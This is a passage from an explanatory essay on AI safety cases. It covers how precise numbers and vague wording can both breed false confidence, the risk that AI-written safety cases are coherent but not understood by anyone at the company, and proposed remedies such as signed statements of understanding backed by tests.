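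Precise numbers can have the same effect, because they look as if somebody has checked them. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that put the risk too low. Bloomfield and Rushby use this example in their 2025 report. The same report gives the chance that faulty software passes its tests as 33.07%, although the table printed for that calculation allows at most 30%. Nothing depends on the result, because the inputs are invented.

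Replacing every number with a word like "high" would not solve the problem, because words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

AI-written safety cases may make false confidence more likely. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. An AI system can now produce a coherent document that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. Still, the studies of news labels described earlier suggest that labels reassure people more than they should.

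Barrett and colleagues propose two remedies that would fit well with labels. The first is to search the argument for simplifications known not to be strictly true, and to ask whether each is true enough for the decision. This could get an assumption like F recorded. The second is a signed statement in which the person responsible for the decision sets out what they do and don't understand. The statement is backed by tests of whether that person can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For M3, one test question might be what would remain of the assessment if F were false. Barrett and colleagues wrote tests of this kind for two trial scenarios, but nobody has taken them yet.
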